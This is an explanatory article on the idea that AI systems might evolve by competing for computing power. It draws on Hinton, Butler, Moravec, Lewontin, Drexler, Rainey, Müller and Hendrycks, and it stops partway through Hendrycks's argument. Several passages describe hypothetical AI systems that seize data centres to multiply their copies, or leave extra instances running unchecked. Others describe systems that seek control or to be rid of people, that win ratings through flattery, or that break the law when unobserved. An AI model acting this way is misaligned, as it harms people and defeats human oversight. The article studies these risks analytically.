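# Evolutionary competition among digital intelligences

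## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

Evolutionary competition among digital intelligences is a hypothetical process in which AI systems compete for computing power, and those that get more of it leave more copies and successors. Over time, the population of AI systems would come to resemble the winners. A digital intelligence here means an AI system, such as one of today's chatbots, whose knowledge consists of numbers, so it can run unchanged on different machines.

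The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. His work on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, earned him a share of the 2018 Turing Award and of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Since leaving Google in May 2023, he has described two stages in the history of intelligence. Biological intelligence evolves first and builds the power stations and chip factories that digital minds need. The digital minds then multiply, and if they start competing with one another, evolution starts again among them. Hinton has told parts of this story in several lectures and interviews, and some of the parts are hard to reconcile.

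### Why biology comes first

At EmTech Digital, a conference that *MIT Technology Review* held in early May 2023, Hinton argued that digital intelligence could not have evolved directly because it needs too much energy and too careful fabrication. Biological intelligence had to evolve first, he said, so that it could build the digital kind. Hinton concluded that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In an interview for the *Spectator* that month, Hinton told Lazarus that "a new stage of evolution" might be coming, in which digital intelligence replaces biological intelligence.

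The argument depends on the fact that natural selection proceeds by small changes, and every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce on the materials and energy around it. A nervous system can begin that way because even a few nerve cells help a worm find food. The worm grows them out of what it eats, and they work tolerably well even when no two are alike. Half a processor does nothing, and a complete one needs a steady supply of electricity and a factory that makes its parts to very fine tolerances. It is hard to think of a series of ancestors, each useful in its own right, that leads from chemistry to a chip factory without an engineer.

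This is an argument from plausibility, since there is only one history to look at. It also needs qualifying, because evolution can certainly produce digital storage. Living cells have copied a digital code, DNA, accurately and with little energy for billions of years. DNA does not carry the knowledge an animal picks up during its life, but a digital mind can copy such knowledge, and the rest of Hinton's scenario follows from that ability.

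Once digital intelligence exists, it can absorb what people have created and then begin to experience the world directly. In Brown's account, Hinton suggests that it might need people "for a while" to run the power stations, and perhaps not after that. Hinton did not say how long this would last, which depends on energy, chips and robots.

The first stage can go ahead without anyone intending the second. Hinton told the EmTech audience that stopping AI development might be rational but was unlikely, because Google would keep competing with Microsoft, and the United States with China.

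### Digital and mortal computation

Hinton's explanation of why digital minds are worth so much electricity grew out of a failed project. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, he recalls spending his last couple of years at Google trying to run large language models on analog hardware, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages instead of strings of zeros and ones. He wanted to cut power use from about a megawatt to about 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses. He never made it work, but the attempt gave him a new respect for digital machines.

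No two pieces of analog hardware behave in quite the same way, and a system that learns on one of them learns to exploit its quirks. The same is true of brains. The weights, the learned connection strengths that determine how a network behaves, are therefore useless in any other device. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. The only way to save any of it is to have a younger machine imitate the older one's outputs, which researchers call distillation. Hinton regards human teaching as a case of distillation. One person produces sentences, and the other works out how to change the connections in their own head so that they would have said the same thing. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, carries his summary of a Cambridge talk on the subject, in which he describes education as "a slow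 and painful process".

Digital hardware uses energy and precision to make every machine compute exactly the same thing, so a model can outlast any particular machine. An engineer can store the weights on a tape, scrap the computer, and load them into a new one built years later, and the model works as before.

Exact copying also lets many copies learn as one. Suppose a developer starts *n* copies of a model from the same weights *w* and gives each a different batch of data. Each copy works out a small change to its weights, Δ*w*₁ for the first copy, Δ*w*₂ for the second, and so on. The developer averages the changes and gives every copy the result:

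*w*(new) = *w* + (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ) / *n*

If the batches are the same size and each change is small, the average is very close to the change a single model would have made after seeing all the data. Each copy now benefits from what the others saw. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He adds that digital machines also have the advantage of backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors. It scales up much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

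At EmTech, Hinton made the point more strongly, saying that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. That describes training, where developers split the data across many processors. It does not mean that each conversation with a released chatbot changes every other copy.

The averaging also requires each weight to do the same job in every copy, which is true of copies that started out identical and have not drifted far apart. Two companies' models, with different designs and training, cannot pool their weights and can only learn from each other's outputs, the slow way people do. Because copies of one model share nearly everything they learn and rival models share little, the natural competitors in Hinton's scenario are whole families of copies.

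### From copies to competitors

The next step uses some terms from evolutionary biology. A copy is a running instance with the same weights as another. A variant is a system that differs from its relatives in some way it can pass on, whether in its weights, code, instructions or stored memory. A lineage is a system and the successors derived from it, such as an old chatbot and the new one a company trains from it.

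Natural selection changes a population when its members have heritable differences that affect how much they reproduce. If a few of the bacteria in an infection happen to resist the antibiotic used to treat it, their descendants soon make up most of the infection, without any planning. Fitness is expected reproductive success. For an AI system, that means roughly how much computing power goes to its copies and successors. A mediocre model running on a million machines is therefore fitter than a brilliant one that nobody runs. Immortality also adds less to fitness than it might seem, because weights stored on tape can last indefinitely but get no computing power while they are there.

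Hinton introduced competition into the scenario in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford on 19 February 2024. As Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema* magazine, summarises the reasoning, when superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) compete, the one that acquires the most resources becomes the smartest. A drive for self-preservation and aggression are then advantages, and the most powerful systems win out. Lofthouse (2024), in *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, took from the same lecture the worry that superintelligences that "go up against each other" might harm everyone else by destroying natural resources.

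A year later Hinton was more specific about what would start the process. In TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), a podcast interview, he imagines a superintelligent AI that comes to want a few more copies of itself and a few fewer of the others. From then on, he says, there is evolution between superintelligent AIs, and people get "left in the dust". He expects the AIs to develop the traits that evolution gave humans, such as competitiveness, fierce loyalty to their own tribe and aggression towards other tribes.

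He has also described a simpler case with two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested chatbot takes more data centres, so it can run more copies and learn from more data. This makes it smarter and better able to take even more of them. A small initial difference in self-interest therefore grows into a large difference in the number of copies, and a bigger advantage makes this happen faster.

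The thought experiment is useful because it makes few assumptions. Neither chatbot has to hate people, or even think about them. But it does assume that a chatbot can get a data centre by its own efforts, whereas companies mostly decide which models run on their chips. A case closer to the present would be a company that gives more machines to whichever chatbot earns more money. Selection would still occur, but it would act on different traits, and someone would be able to stop it.

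Hinton's wording also makes the trigger sound more deliberate than it has to be. An AI's wish for more copies of itself would be enough to start the process, but evolution could begin without one. Biologists call a trait selfish if it spreads its bearer or its bearer's lineage at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI agent that left extra instances of itself running out of habit would increase its numbers relative to rivals that didn't, provided its successors inherited the habit and nobody shut the extra instances down.

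It is unclear how likely Hinton thinks any of this is. In the TechStuff interview he introduced it with "if that ever happens" and gave no odds. The interviewer asked about his well-known estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years, an estimate that covers extinction by any route. Hinton answered that he just makes such numbers up, and that he is sure only that the chance of machines taking over is well above 1 per cent and well below 99.

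### Minds without an evolutionary past

Hinton also gave a reason for comfort in the lecture where he warned of aggressive, competing superintelligences. He wrote in the abstract that digital intelligences "are immortal and did not evolve", and that this should make them less susceptible to religion and wars. The University of Oxford's news report of the event, *Romanes Lecture* (2024), puts the claim in the present tense, saying that digital intelligence "does not evolve".

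It is fair to say that AI systems did not evolve, as a statement about their origins. Natural selection gave human beings motives such as finding food and staying alive, and at EmTech Hinton pointed out that AI has no such built-in motives. Engineers made these systems, and their predecessors never had to fight off rival groups. Hinton's warning about competition is consistent with this because it is a conditional claim about the future. But the comfort lasts only as long as the condition stays unmet, and Hinton's scenario contradicts the claim that digital minds can never evolve.

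Even the claim about origins is less reassuring than it seems, because evolution is only one way to acquire a drive. A chatbot learns from human writing, which is full of evolved motives. Brown records Hinton's remark that AI can learn to manipulate people from novels and from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote".

An agent that can set its own subgoals (intermediate aims on the way to a task) may also come to seek control by reasoning that it helps with almost any task. Hinton compares this to a parent in a hurry who lets a three-year-old try to tie a shoelace for a few minutes and then takes over. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his later warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even with no bad actor involved.

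People often conflate the subgoal argument with the evolutionary one, but they rest on different assumptions. The subgoal argument assumes at least one system clever enough to see that power is useful, while the evolutionary argument assumes several systems with heritable differences, none of which has to be clever. Evidence that a model seeks control in a test therefore supports the subgoal argument directly but the evolutionary one only slightly. In the TechStuff interview, Hinton puts the two in sequence, saying that AIs take control to get things done and that the situation "gets worse" if they then begin to compete over copies.

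By May 2026 Hinton had placed the competition earlier, among the companies developing AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a New York talk in which Hinton traced human tribalism to competition between warring bands of chimps and then compared it with the race between AI companies to build the smartest possible system. He thought that race would lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us". In this version companies select for intelligence, without the AIs having to grab anything, and give little attention to kindness towards people because it does little to help them compete. Hinton would prefer developers to try "lots and lots of bets" in the hope of producing better beings, which amounts to asking for a different kind of selection.

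The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within days that language models are not beings. In Lichtenberg's account, he calls them interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings, and argues that human-sounding output is no evidence of experience. If Marcus is right, Hinton's talk of what an AI "wants" needs rewording. The evolutionary argument is less affected, since selection acts on viruses, and nobody supposes that a virus has experiences. The argument requires systems that vary, pass on their differences and spread at different rates.

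### Butler, Turing and Moravec

The idea dates back to June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. The English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent, and traced the pocket watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

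In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler addressed the seemingly decisive objection that machines do not breed. He pointed out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People might help machines reproduce in the same way. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant all this, since in 1865 he had published another piece that treated machines as extra limbs of the human body, which would mean they were not rivals to anyone.

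Lambert's *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?* describes Hinton telling a Cambridge audience in 2023 that humans may be "a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence", and connects the fear with a prediction that Alan Turing made in 1951. Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long. He noted that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, which anticipates two of Hinton's points about digital minds. He thought people should expect the machines to take control eventually, and he cited the novel *Erewhon* for how this might happen.

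The closest precedent for Hinton's two stages is *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals that copied their own patterns. Some of these crystals came to make carbon-based molecules because the molecules helped them persist. Eventually the molecules could copy themselves without the clay, and did it better. Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover. Moravec proposed that a second takeover was under way, in which human culture and its machines were replacing DNA as the molecules had replaced the clay. Once machines could maintain and reproduce themselves, they would no longer need the organisms that built them. Moravec looked forward to this and thought of the machines as humanity's children. Hinton tells nearly the same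 story as a warning, and told TechStuff that he hopes people stay in control.

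## Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

Hinton's scenario depends on AI systems being able to evolve in the sense that bacteria do. The usual test comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 stated three conditions that apply to anything that multiplies, living or not. Two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, start their analysis of AI from his list:

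- Variation: the members of a population differ in their make-up or behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect reproduction.

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction that depend on the inherited traits. Natural selection occurs if and only if all three hold. Suppose two customer-service chatbots compete for contracts. One settles complaints faster and wins more contracts, and each new client gets an exact copy of it. The faster chatbot becomes more common, so the population of chatbots has evolved. Managers made every decision in this process, but Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them too.

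Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) concludes that modern AI systems already meet the conditions, because people can copy models, the models differ, and developers reuse the ones that do well. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a member of the population, and there are at least five candidates.

| Unit | What differs between members | What offspring inherit | What reproduction would be |
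|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Only the task in hand | All the weights, nothing from the task | Starting another instance |
| Set of weights | Effects of further training or merging | The weights, as a starting point | Duplicating the file and adjusting it |
| Agent with code and memory | Instructions, tools, stored notes | Whichever files go across | Launching a new agent from the old one's files |
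| Family of models | Design, training data, methods | Data, code and know-how, sometimes weights | Releasing a successor or a spin-off |
| Firm | Products, routines, staff | Usually little | Founding a similar firm, which is rare |

### Why identical copies do not evolve

A running copy of an AI model is easy to multiply and passes on its weights exactly, but it lacks the variation that natural selection requires. An operator may start a thousand copies of a chatbot in the morning and shut down nine hundred at night, but the hundred that keep running have no trait that the others lacked.

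A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Suppose a lineage makes up a share *q* of a population. Its members leave *g*₁ successors each, and everyone else leaves *g*₂. In the next generation its share is

*q*(new) = *q* *g*₁ / (*q* *g*₁ + (1 − *q*) *g*₂)

When *g*₁ equals *g*₂, the right-hand side is *q*, so the share stays the same from one generation to the next. With a ten per cent advantage, a lineage that starts with half the population has more than 99 per cent of it after fifty generations.

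Copies that kept learning separately would become different from one another, and selection could then act on the differences. The pooling that Hinton describes prevents this by making the copies identical again.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show a gentler version of the same effect in a mathematical model. The environment has just changed. A share *q* of the population already behaves in the best way for the new conditions, and the rest still behave in the old way. If the number *f* describes the behaviour of these laggards and *p* the best behaviour, the population's average distance from the best is

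average gap = (1 − *q*) × (*f* − *p*)

Selection narrows the gap by raising *q*, as the better-adapted lineage replaces less-adapted individuals, while learning narrows it by moving *f* towards *p*. If the less-adapted individuals close half of their remaining distance in each generation and pass on the improvement, only 1/32 of the distance is left after five generations. By then the two groups reproduce at almost the same rate, so selection has little further effect. Without learning, selection cannot introduce the better behaviour if no individual has it at the outset. Mutation could, but Lo and Zhao leave it out of the model.

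Pooling removes differences only within the pool, so selection can still act between rival families of copies.

### Where heritable differences come from

Errors in copying DNA produce variation in organisms. Boudry and Friederich note that the rate in animal and plant cells is generally no more than one mutation per ten billion base pairs in each generation. They think it is unclear what would play the same role in AI. Computers routinely check files for copying errors, and a random change to one weight would rarely improve a model. For now, most variation comes from people deliberately changing models.

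One method is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains existing weights further on narrower material, such as legal documents. Every copy of the resulting model carries the changes, and another developer can fine-tune it again. Models whose weights anyone may download therefore have family trees, in which some branches grow and others go unused. These models meet all three conditions, although people do the copying, much as bumblebees help clover reproduce in Butler's example.

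An agent can vary even if its weights never change. An agent is a model together with software that lets it take actions, usually with written instructions and a store of notes. Two agents with the same weights will behave differently if only one has notes on how to get past a website's login page. Those notes are heritable if a new agent starts with them, but not if the software deletes them when the task ends. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore want risk assessments to cover the whole agentic system around a model. Ordinary computer viruses copy themselves, but Boudry and Friederich count most of them as a marginal case because they have no source of new variants. An agent that copied itself and edited its own instructions would have such a source.

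Lewontin's conditions don't require a system to copy itself. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* points out that when researchers breed neural networks to perform a task, an outside program usually copies and mutates them. But a system that only improves itself does not meet the conditions. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* makes this distinction in discussing recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI might repeatedly redesign itself. A program that rewrites its own code for a year may become much more capable, but it is still a single program. For selection to occur, it would have to keep several versions running and let them multiply at different rates.

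Families of models are harder to classify. A successor trained from scratch inherits none of its predecessor's weights, but it gets much of the same data and code and often learns from the older model's outputs. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, does not regard this as reproduction. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he describes today's large models as persisting without descent. Retraining changes them and they keep the improvements, but they have no offspring. On this view, the next version of a chatbot is a later stage of the same chatbot.

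Rainey's description fits a company that switches off each version when the next one is ready. It fits less well when old versions, specialised versions and other people's adaptations all run side by side, because they share an ancestor and compete for the same machines. Freely downloadable models are closer to the second case. But there are few major model families, and in a small population luck can easily outweigh a modest difference in fitness, so one cancelled data centre could decide which family survives.

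Firms vary and compete, but Rainey objects that they do not ordinarily reproduce, since a successful firm gets bigger instead of producing young firms that resemble it. Products do better on Lewontin's test because, as Boudry and Friederich say, they differ, new ones descend from old ones, and customers decide which lines continue. So when people say that the market selects among AI companies, it is mostly the companies' models that evolve.

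### How Darwinian is AI evolution?

Lewontin's test is easy to pass, and some populations that pass it are very different from a population of finches. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a graded alternative in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He represented each population as a point in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that affect how evolution works. They include how closely offspring resemble their parents, whether some parts specialise in reproduction as eggs and sperm do, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident.

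Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. In a smooth landscape, similar designs have similar fitness, so a population can improve by small steps. A population on a rugged landscape soon gets stuck at a mediocre design because every small change makes it worse. Standard cases of evolution combine a fairly smooth landscape with plenty of variation and accurate but imperfect copying. Slime moulds, growing empires and most computer viruses are further from these standard cases.

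Boudry and Friederich argue that AI differs greatly from standard cases of natural selection in where variation comes from, how traits pass between lineages, how large the changes are, and how much intelligence guides the process. They think intelligent guidance matters most. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which results to keep. Choosing has the greater effect, because a breeder can get the traits he wants even from random variation.

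Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers borrow improvements from one another, since the lines of descent become tangled. This goes further than the biology supports. Bacteria take up genes from other species, as they mention, and antibiotic resistance is still one of the clearest examples of natural selection. Borrowing changes which unit one should follow. A resistance gene can spread through many kinds of bacteria, so it has its own history. With AI, the unit might be a set of instructions that spreads through thousands of otherwise unrelated agents.

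Their point about large changes is stronger. A company can discard a design and start again, which no animal lineage can do, so it can reach a very different and better design without going through worse ones in between. Starting again also weakens heredity, because a model built from scratch may share little with the one it replaces.

The picture is mixed on some of Godfrey-Smith's other dimensions. The master file of weights and the copies that serve users are somewhat like an animal's germ line and body, since what happens to a copy in use normally doesn't change the master file. However, a model's success often has little to do with its own qualities. A mediocre model will still spread if it comes installed on a popular phone.

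AI may still change quickly, just as engineers have improved aircraft much faster than evolution improved wings. But its distance from the standard cases of natural selection weakens the inference from the behaviour of wild animals to the behaviour of AI. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and will therefore tend to produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that the conditions are too weak to support that conclusion, since docile farm animals meet them too.

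### What does machine learning select?

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) approaches the question from the training process. He argues that selection in nature acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before it breeds passes nothing on. Every mental ability in animals exists because it once served survival and reproduction.

In machine learning, Drexler says, training selects the parameters, or weights, that reduce errors on a set of tasks. Researchers select the architectures (the overall designs of networks) that learn efficiently, and the training procedures and data that reliably produce useful systems. Nobody rewards a system for continuing to exist. He concludes that AI systems by default have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task and have no foundational drive to preserve themselves.

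He adds that a dead organism contributes nothing to the next generation, whereas in gradient descent, the standard training method, even a poor set of weights provides information by showing which direction to move in. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, offer a more Darwinian description. A network starts with a huge supply of random weight patterns, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. But they stress that training only selects, with no way to add new variation on top of what the network has already learned. Both accounts describe a process inside a single model, where the pressure is towards doing the training task well.

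Drexler often uses the word "system" for something with no lasting individual for selection to act on. An application may run dozens of specialised models for a few seconds each. When many copies share what they learn, the knowledge persists whether or not any particular copy does.

Drexler's argument is compatible with selection on whole systems. He accepts that companies deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, and withdrawing an unpopular chatbot is a choice about a whole system. Selection on parts is also not unique to machines, since many biologists describe natural selection as acting on genes. The important difference is that a zebra's genes reach the next generation only if some zebra carrying them survives and breeds, while a chatbot's weights can last without any copy of the chatbot doing anything to protect itself.

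The argument therefore holds only as long as a system's conduct has little effect on whether it spreads. Boudry assumes this in *What Does AI Want?* when he says that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because deception does not affect whether the model spreads. That is true of a model with fixed weights whose makers ignore how it behaves in use. If the makers train the next version on conversations that users rated highly, habits that win high ratings, including flattery, will carry over. If an agent could pay for its own computing, its conduct would affect its spread more directly.

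Drexler accepts that such cases could arise. In a note to the essay, he lists ways systems might come to behave as if they wanted to survive, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), imitation of human goals, and designs that maintain goals over time. He also mentions economic pressure on AI and corporate entities, and adds "beware!" He calls these risks contingent because they come from particular conditions and choices, which people can change. His essay therefore describes how AI development works at present and what it produces by default, and leaves open what a different kind of selection would produce.

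### Variation by design and inheritance by transfer

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels consider what would happen if that different kind of selection took hold. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They expect such systems to evolve faster than organisms, partly because better variants need not arise by chance.

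Mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, and a bacterium facing a new antibiotic cannot work out which gene would help. A language model, by contrast, can read its own program, reason about which function is missing, and then write the code or look for it online. Lo and Zhao include a simple form of this in their model, which they call agent-directed evolution. In each generation, an agent produces several variants of its behaviour, an outside evaluator picks the best, and the agent continues learning from that variant. They assume, optimistically, that every variant moves at least slightly in the right direction.

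AI systems can also inherit acquired traits, an idea associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the strong arms he developed through work, but a developer can write what an AI has learned in use into the weights or memory from which its successors start. This can weaken natural selection, because if every system receives every lesson, the differences between them disappear, as they do among pooled copies. A population would keep both the inherited lessons and the differences if each lineage passed its lessons only to its own successors, which is roughly what competing companies do.

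The transfer of ready-made components makes the contrast with animals even greater. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues point to adapters and model merging. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves. In a common design, the developer leaves a large table of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

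*W*(new) = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has only eight columns and *A* only eight rows, together they hold about 65,500, or 0.4 per cent as many. Someone can post a file of these smaller matrices online, and anyone with the same base model can load it and add a new skill within minutes. Merging combines the weights of two related fine-tuned models, for example by averaging them, so that one model inherits something from both. This is a little like sexual reproduction, except that there can be more than two parents and an engineer can choose how much each contributes.

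The paper compares this kind of borrowing to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages, and to the way a cancer uses developmental programs already in its host's genome. But an adapter generally works only with the base model it was trained for, and merging, like pooling, needs closely related models. These limits create barriers between families of models, much like those between species. Code, written instructions and notes in plain language cross these barriers easily, so they will probably spread most widely.

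These mechanisms all speed up adaptation and move AI further from Godfrey-Smith's standard cases. Boudry and Friederich take that as a reason to doubt that evolution would make AI behave like wild animals, even if advanced AI systems directed it. Müller and colleagues worry about how much faster selection would become if nobody controlled it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a designer can supply the variants while competition determines which of them spread. They disagree mostly about who or what determines which variants spread.

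### Would this be a new phase of evolution?

Most evolution consists of small replacements, such as one gene variant taking over from another. In Intellect Interviews' *Major Transitions in Evolution*, Szathmáry distinguishes these from the few times lower-level units combined into a higher-level one. He and the British biologist John Maynard Smith made the idea famous with a 1995 book. In these transitions, genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which animals and plants descend, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Szathmáry's list also includes human societies with language, which changed how people store and transmit information.

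The parts give up much of their independence in the process. A liver cell can divide, but none of its descendants outlives the body. Copies of its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so selection favors genes that make liver cells keep the body healthy. In cancer, a line of cells stops doing this and multiplies at the body's expense.

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring about another major transition, a possible "Life 2.0" with new units of evolution and a new physical basis. According to The Brighter Side of News, they see signs of this in growing complexity, new forms of heredity such as adapters and merging recipes, and teams of agents that begin to work as larger units. They also say AI has not crossed two thresholds, self-maintenance and open-ended evolution, because people maintain it and the rules under which they deploy it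 limit its evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) allow that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps". But in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry warns that a new transition could end with evolvable AI replacing or at least dominating humans.

Open Forum questions whether these signs show that a major transition has begun. Growing complexity and reorganised information also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are poor evidence of something so rare. A program that assembles a team of twenty agents for a task and dissolves it an hour later has not created a new individual, because the team leaves no offspring. Teams would begin to qualify as individuals if they gave rise to new teams that resembled them, and if their members could no longer spread except as part of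 a team.

Identical agents would have an advantage in cooperating. Cells in a body mostly cooperate because they come from one fertilised egg and have the same genes, and copies of one model are at least as similar to each other. Copies with separate memories could still diverge, as a cell does when it turns cancerous.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a major evolutionary transition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes changes in how life stores and transmits information from transitions that also create a new kind of individual. Digital minds that copied their knowledge directly would certainly change how information is stored and transmitted, but whether they formed new individuals would depend on which things reproduced as wholes.

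Rainey proposes that the new individual might include people. Biologists have long struggled to explain how a group starts to reproduce as a group, since natural selection cannot favour good groups until groups have offspring. Rainey argues that the surroundings can at first make groups reproduce. He calls this ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with a pond in which bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can grow there only by clinging to reeds. Each reed carries a separate mat of cells. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat settle on the empty reed and found a new one like their own. The mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although no cell has evolved any ability to form a mat.

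In a laboratory demonstration in Rainey's paper, experimenters filled sixty small wells with equal numbers of two bacterial strains, identical except that one glowed green and the other red, so that an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose thirty of these communities and used two samples of about a hundred cells from each to start the next sixty. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, mixtures survived. Selection among communities had overcome selection among cells, but only because the experimenters kept choosing. Rainey predicts that strains selected this way would eventually evolve ways of staying together without the experimenters' help.

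For people and AI, the scaffold would be a social rule, such as one giving every child an AI system copied from those of its parents. Children already resemble their parents genetically, and under this rule their AI systems would resemble their parents' systems too. Each pair of person and AI would then have offspring pairs that resembled it. If some pairs led to more children than others, selection could act on the pair. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) develop this idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, arguing that growing interdependence could make humans and AI function as one integrated individual under selection at the collective level.

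Rainey considered such transitions "imminently realizable" in 2023. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried his paper, places his proposal in a "more speculative" line of enquiry. The caution seems right, because human generations last decades and companies replace their models within months. By the time a child grew up, updates would have replaced most of what its AI system had inherited with the same material that every other child's system received. The AI systems in the pairs would then lose their heritable differences, as pooled copies do. For Rainey's scheme to work, some part of each system, perhaps its memory of the family, would have to survive the updates and affect how many children people had.

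In his 2026 paper, Rainey distinguishes three possibilities by what reproduces. A lasting AI infrastructure with no offspring, which is how he sees today's models, can change the conditions under which people evolve but cannot by itself form a new individual with them. AI lineages that reproduce independently could become partners of humans, as the ancestors of complex cells did with each other, provided something kept the partners' interests aligned. In the third case, AI passes from parents to children. Rainey calls this kind of transition autogenic because one partner began as a product of the other. He warns that biological products can break away, as did a tumour that spreads between dogs, which began as the cells of a single animal and is now a separate lineage that lives at the expense of its hosts.

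Businesses might meet the conditions for natural selection sooner than families. Rainey suggests that a firm could put its routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision rules into a portable AI system. Copying the system to a new place and hiring people to work with it would create a descendant firm that resembled its parent. Firms would then be able to reproduce, which they can't do now, and the market would favour those that copied themselves most reliably. He expects such firms to hire and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. This process would not depend on slow human generations or on a rule about children. But the copies would have to keep their distinctive routines, which they might not do if every firm rented the same model from the same supplier.

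The partner that starts the process may not end up in charge. In the merger that produced the complex cell, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey thinks humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Müller and colleagues' Life 2.0, by contrast, would eventually have to manage without human maintenance. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a composite of humans and AI could qualify as an individual in the evolutionary sense without being a single mind. Becoming a single mind would take further organisation.

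## Do people or competitive pressures decide which AI systems spread?

People decide which AI systems spread in the sense that they build the systems, release them and pay for the machines they run on. But competition can limit their choices, as it does for a dairy farmer, who decides which cows to breed from but will soon be out of business if the cows give little milk. The dispute over AI is partly about how much freedom developers have in these choices, and partly about how long developers will be the ones making them.

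In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces leaves developers little freedom. Boudry and Friederich think that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, mostly favouring helpful and obedient ones. Müller and colleagues accept that human-directed selection differs from uncontrolled selection, but they think AI development is moving from the first towards the second. They argued this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Boudry answered in an essay and then in *Domesticated, not feral*, a short commentary in the same journal, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July.

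### The case that competition decides

Hendrycks begins with a story in which everything goes well. One laboratory with trustworthy researchers discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to develop their own. The intentions of a few good people then shape nearly every advanced AI in the world. Hendrycks thinks this is very unlikely, mainly because there will be many developers.

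In the story he finds more realistic, companies give their AI agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less careful company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can break it when doing so would be profitable and nobody would notice, so on average it does better. Managers who have checked an agent's work for months without finding a mistake stop checking to save money. Companies that resist these changes lose ground to competitors and end up copying their designs, even though nobody in the story wants a dangerous AI.

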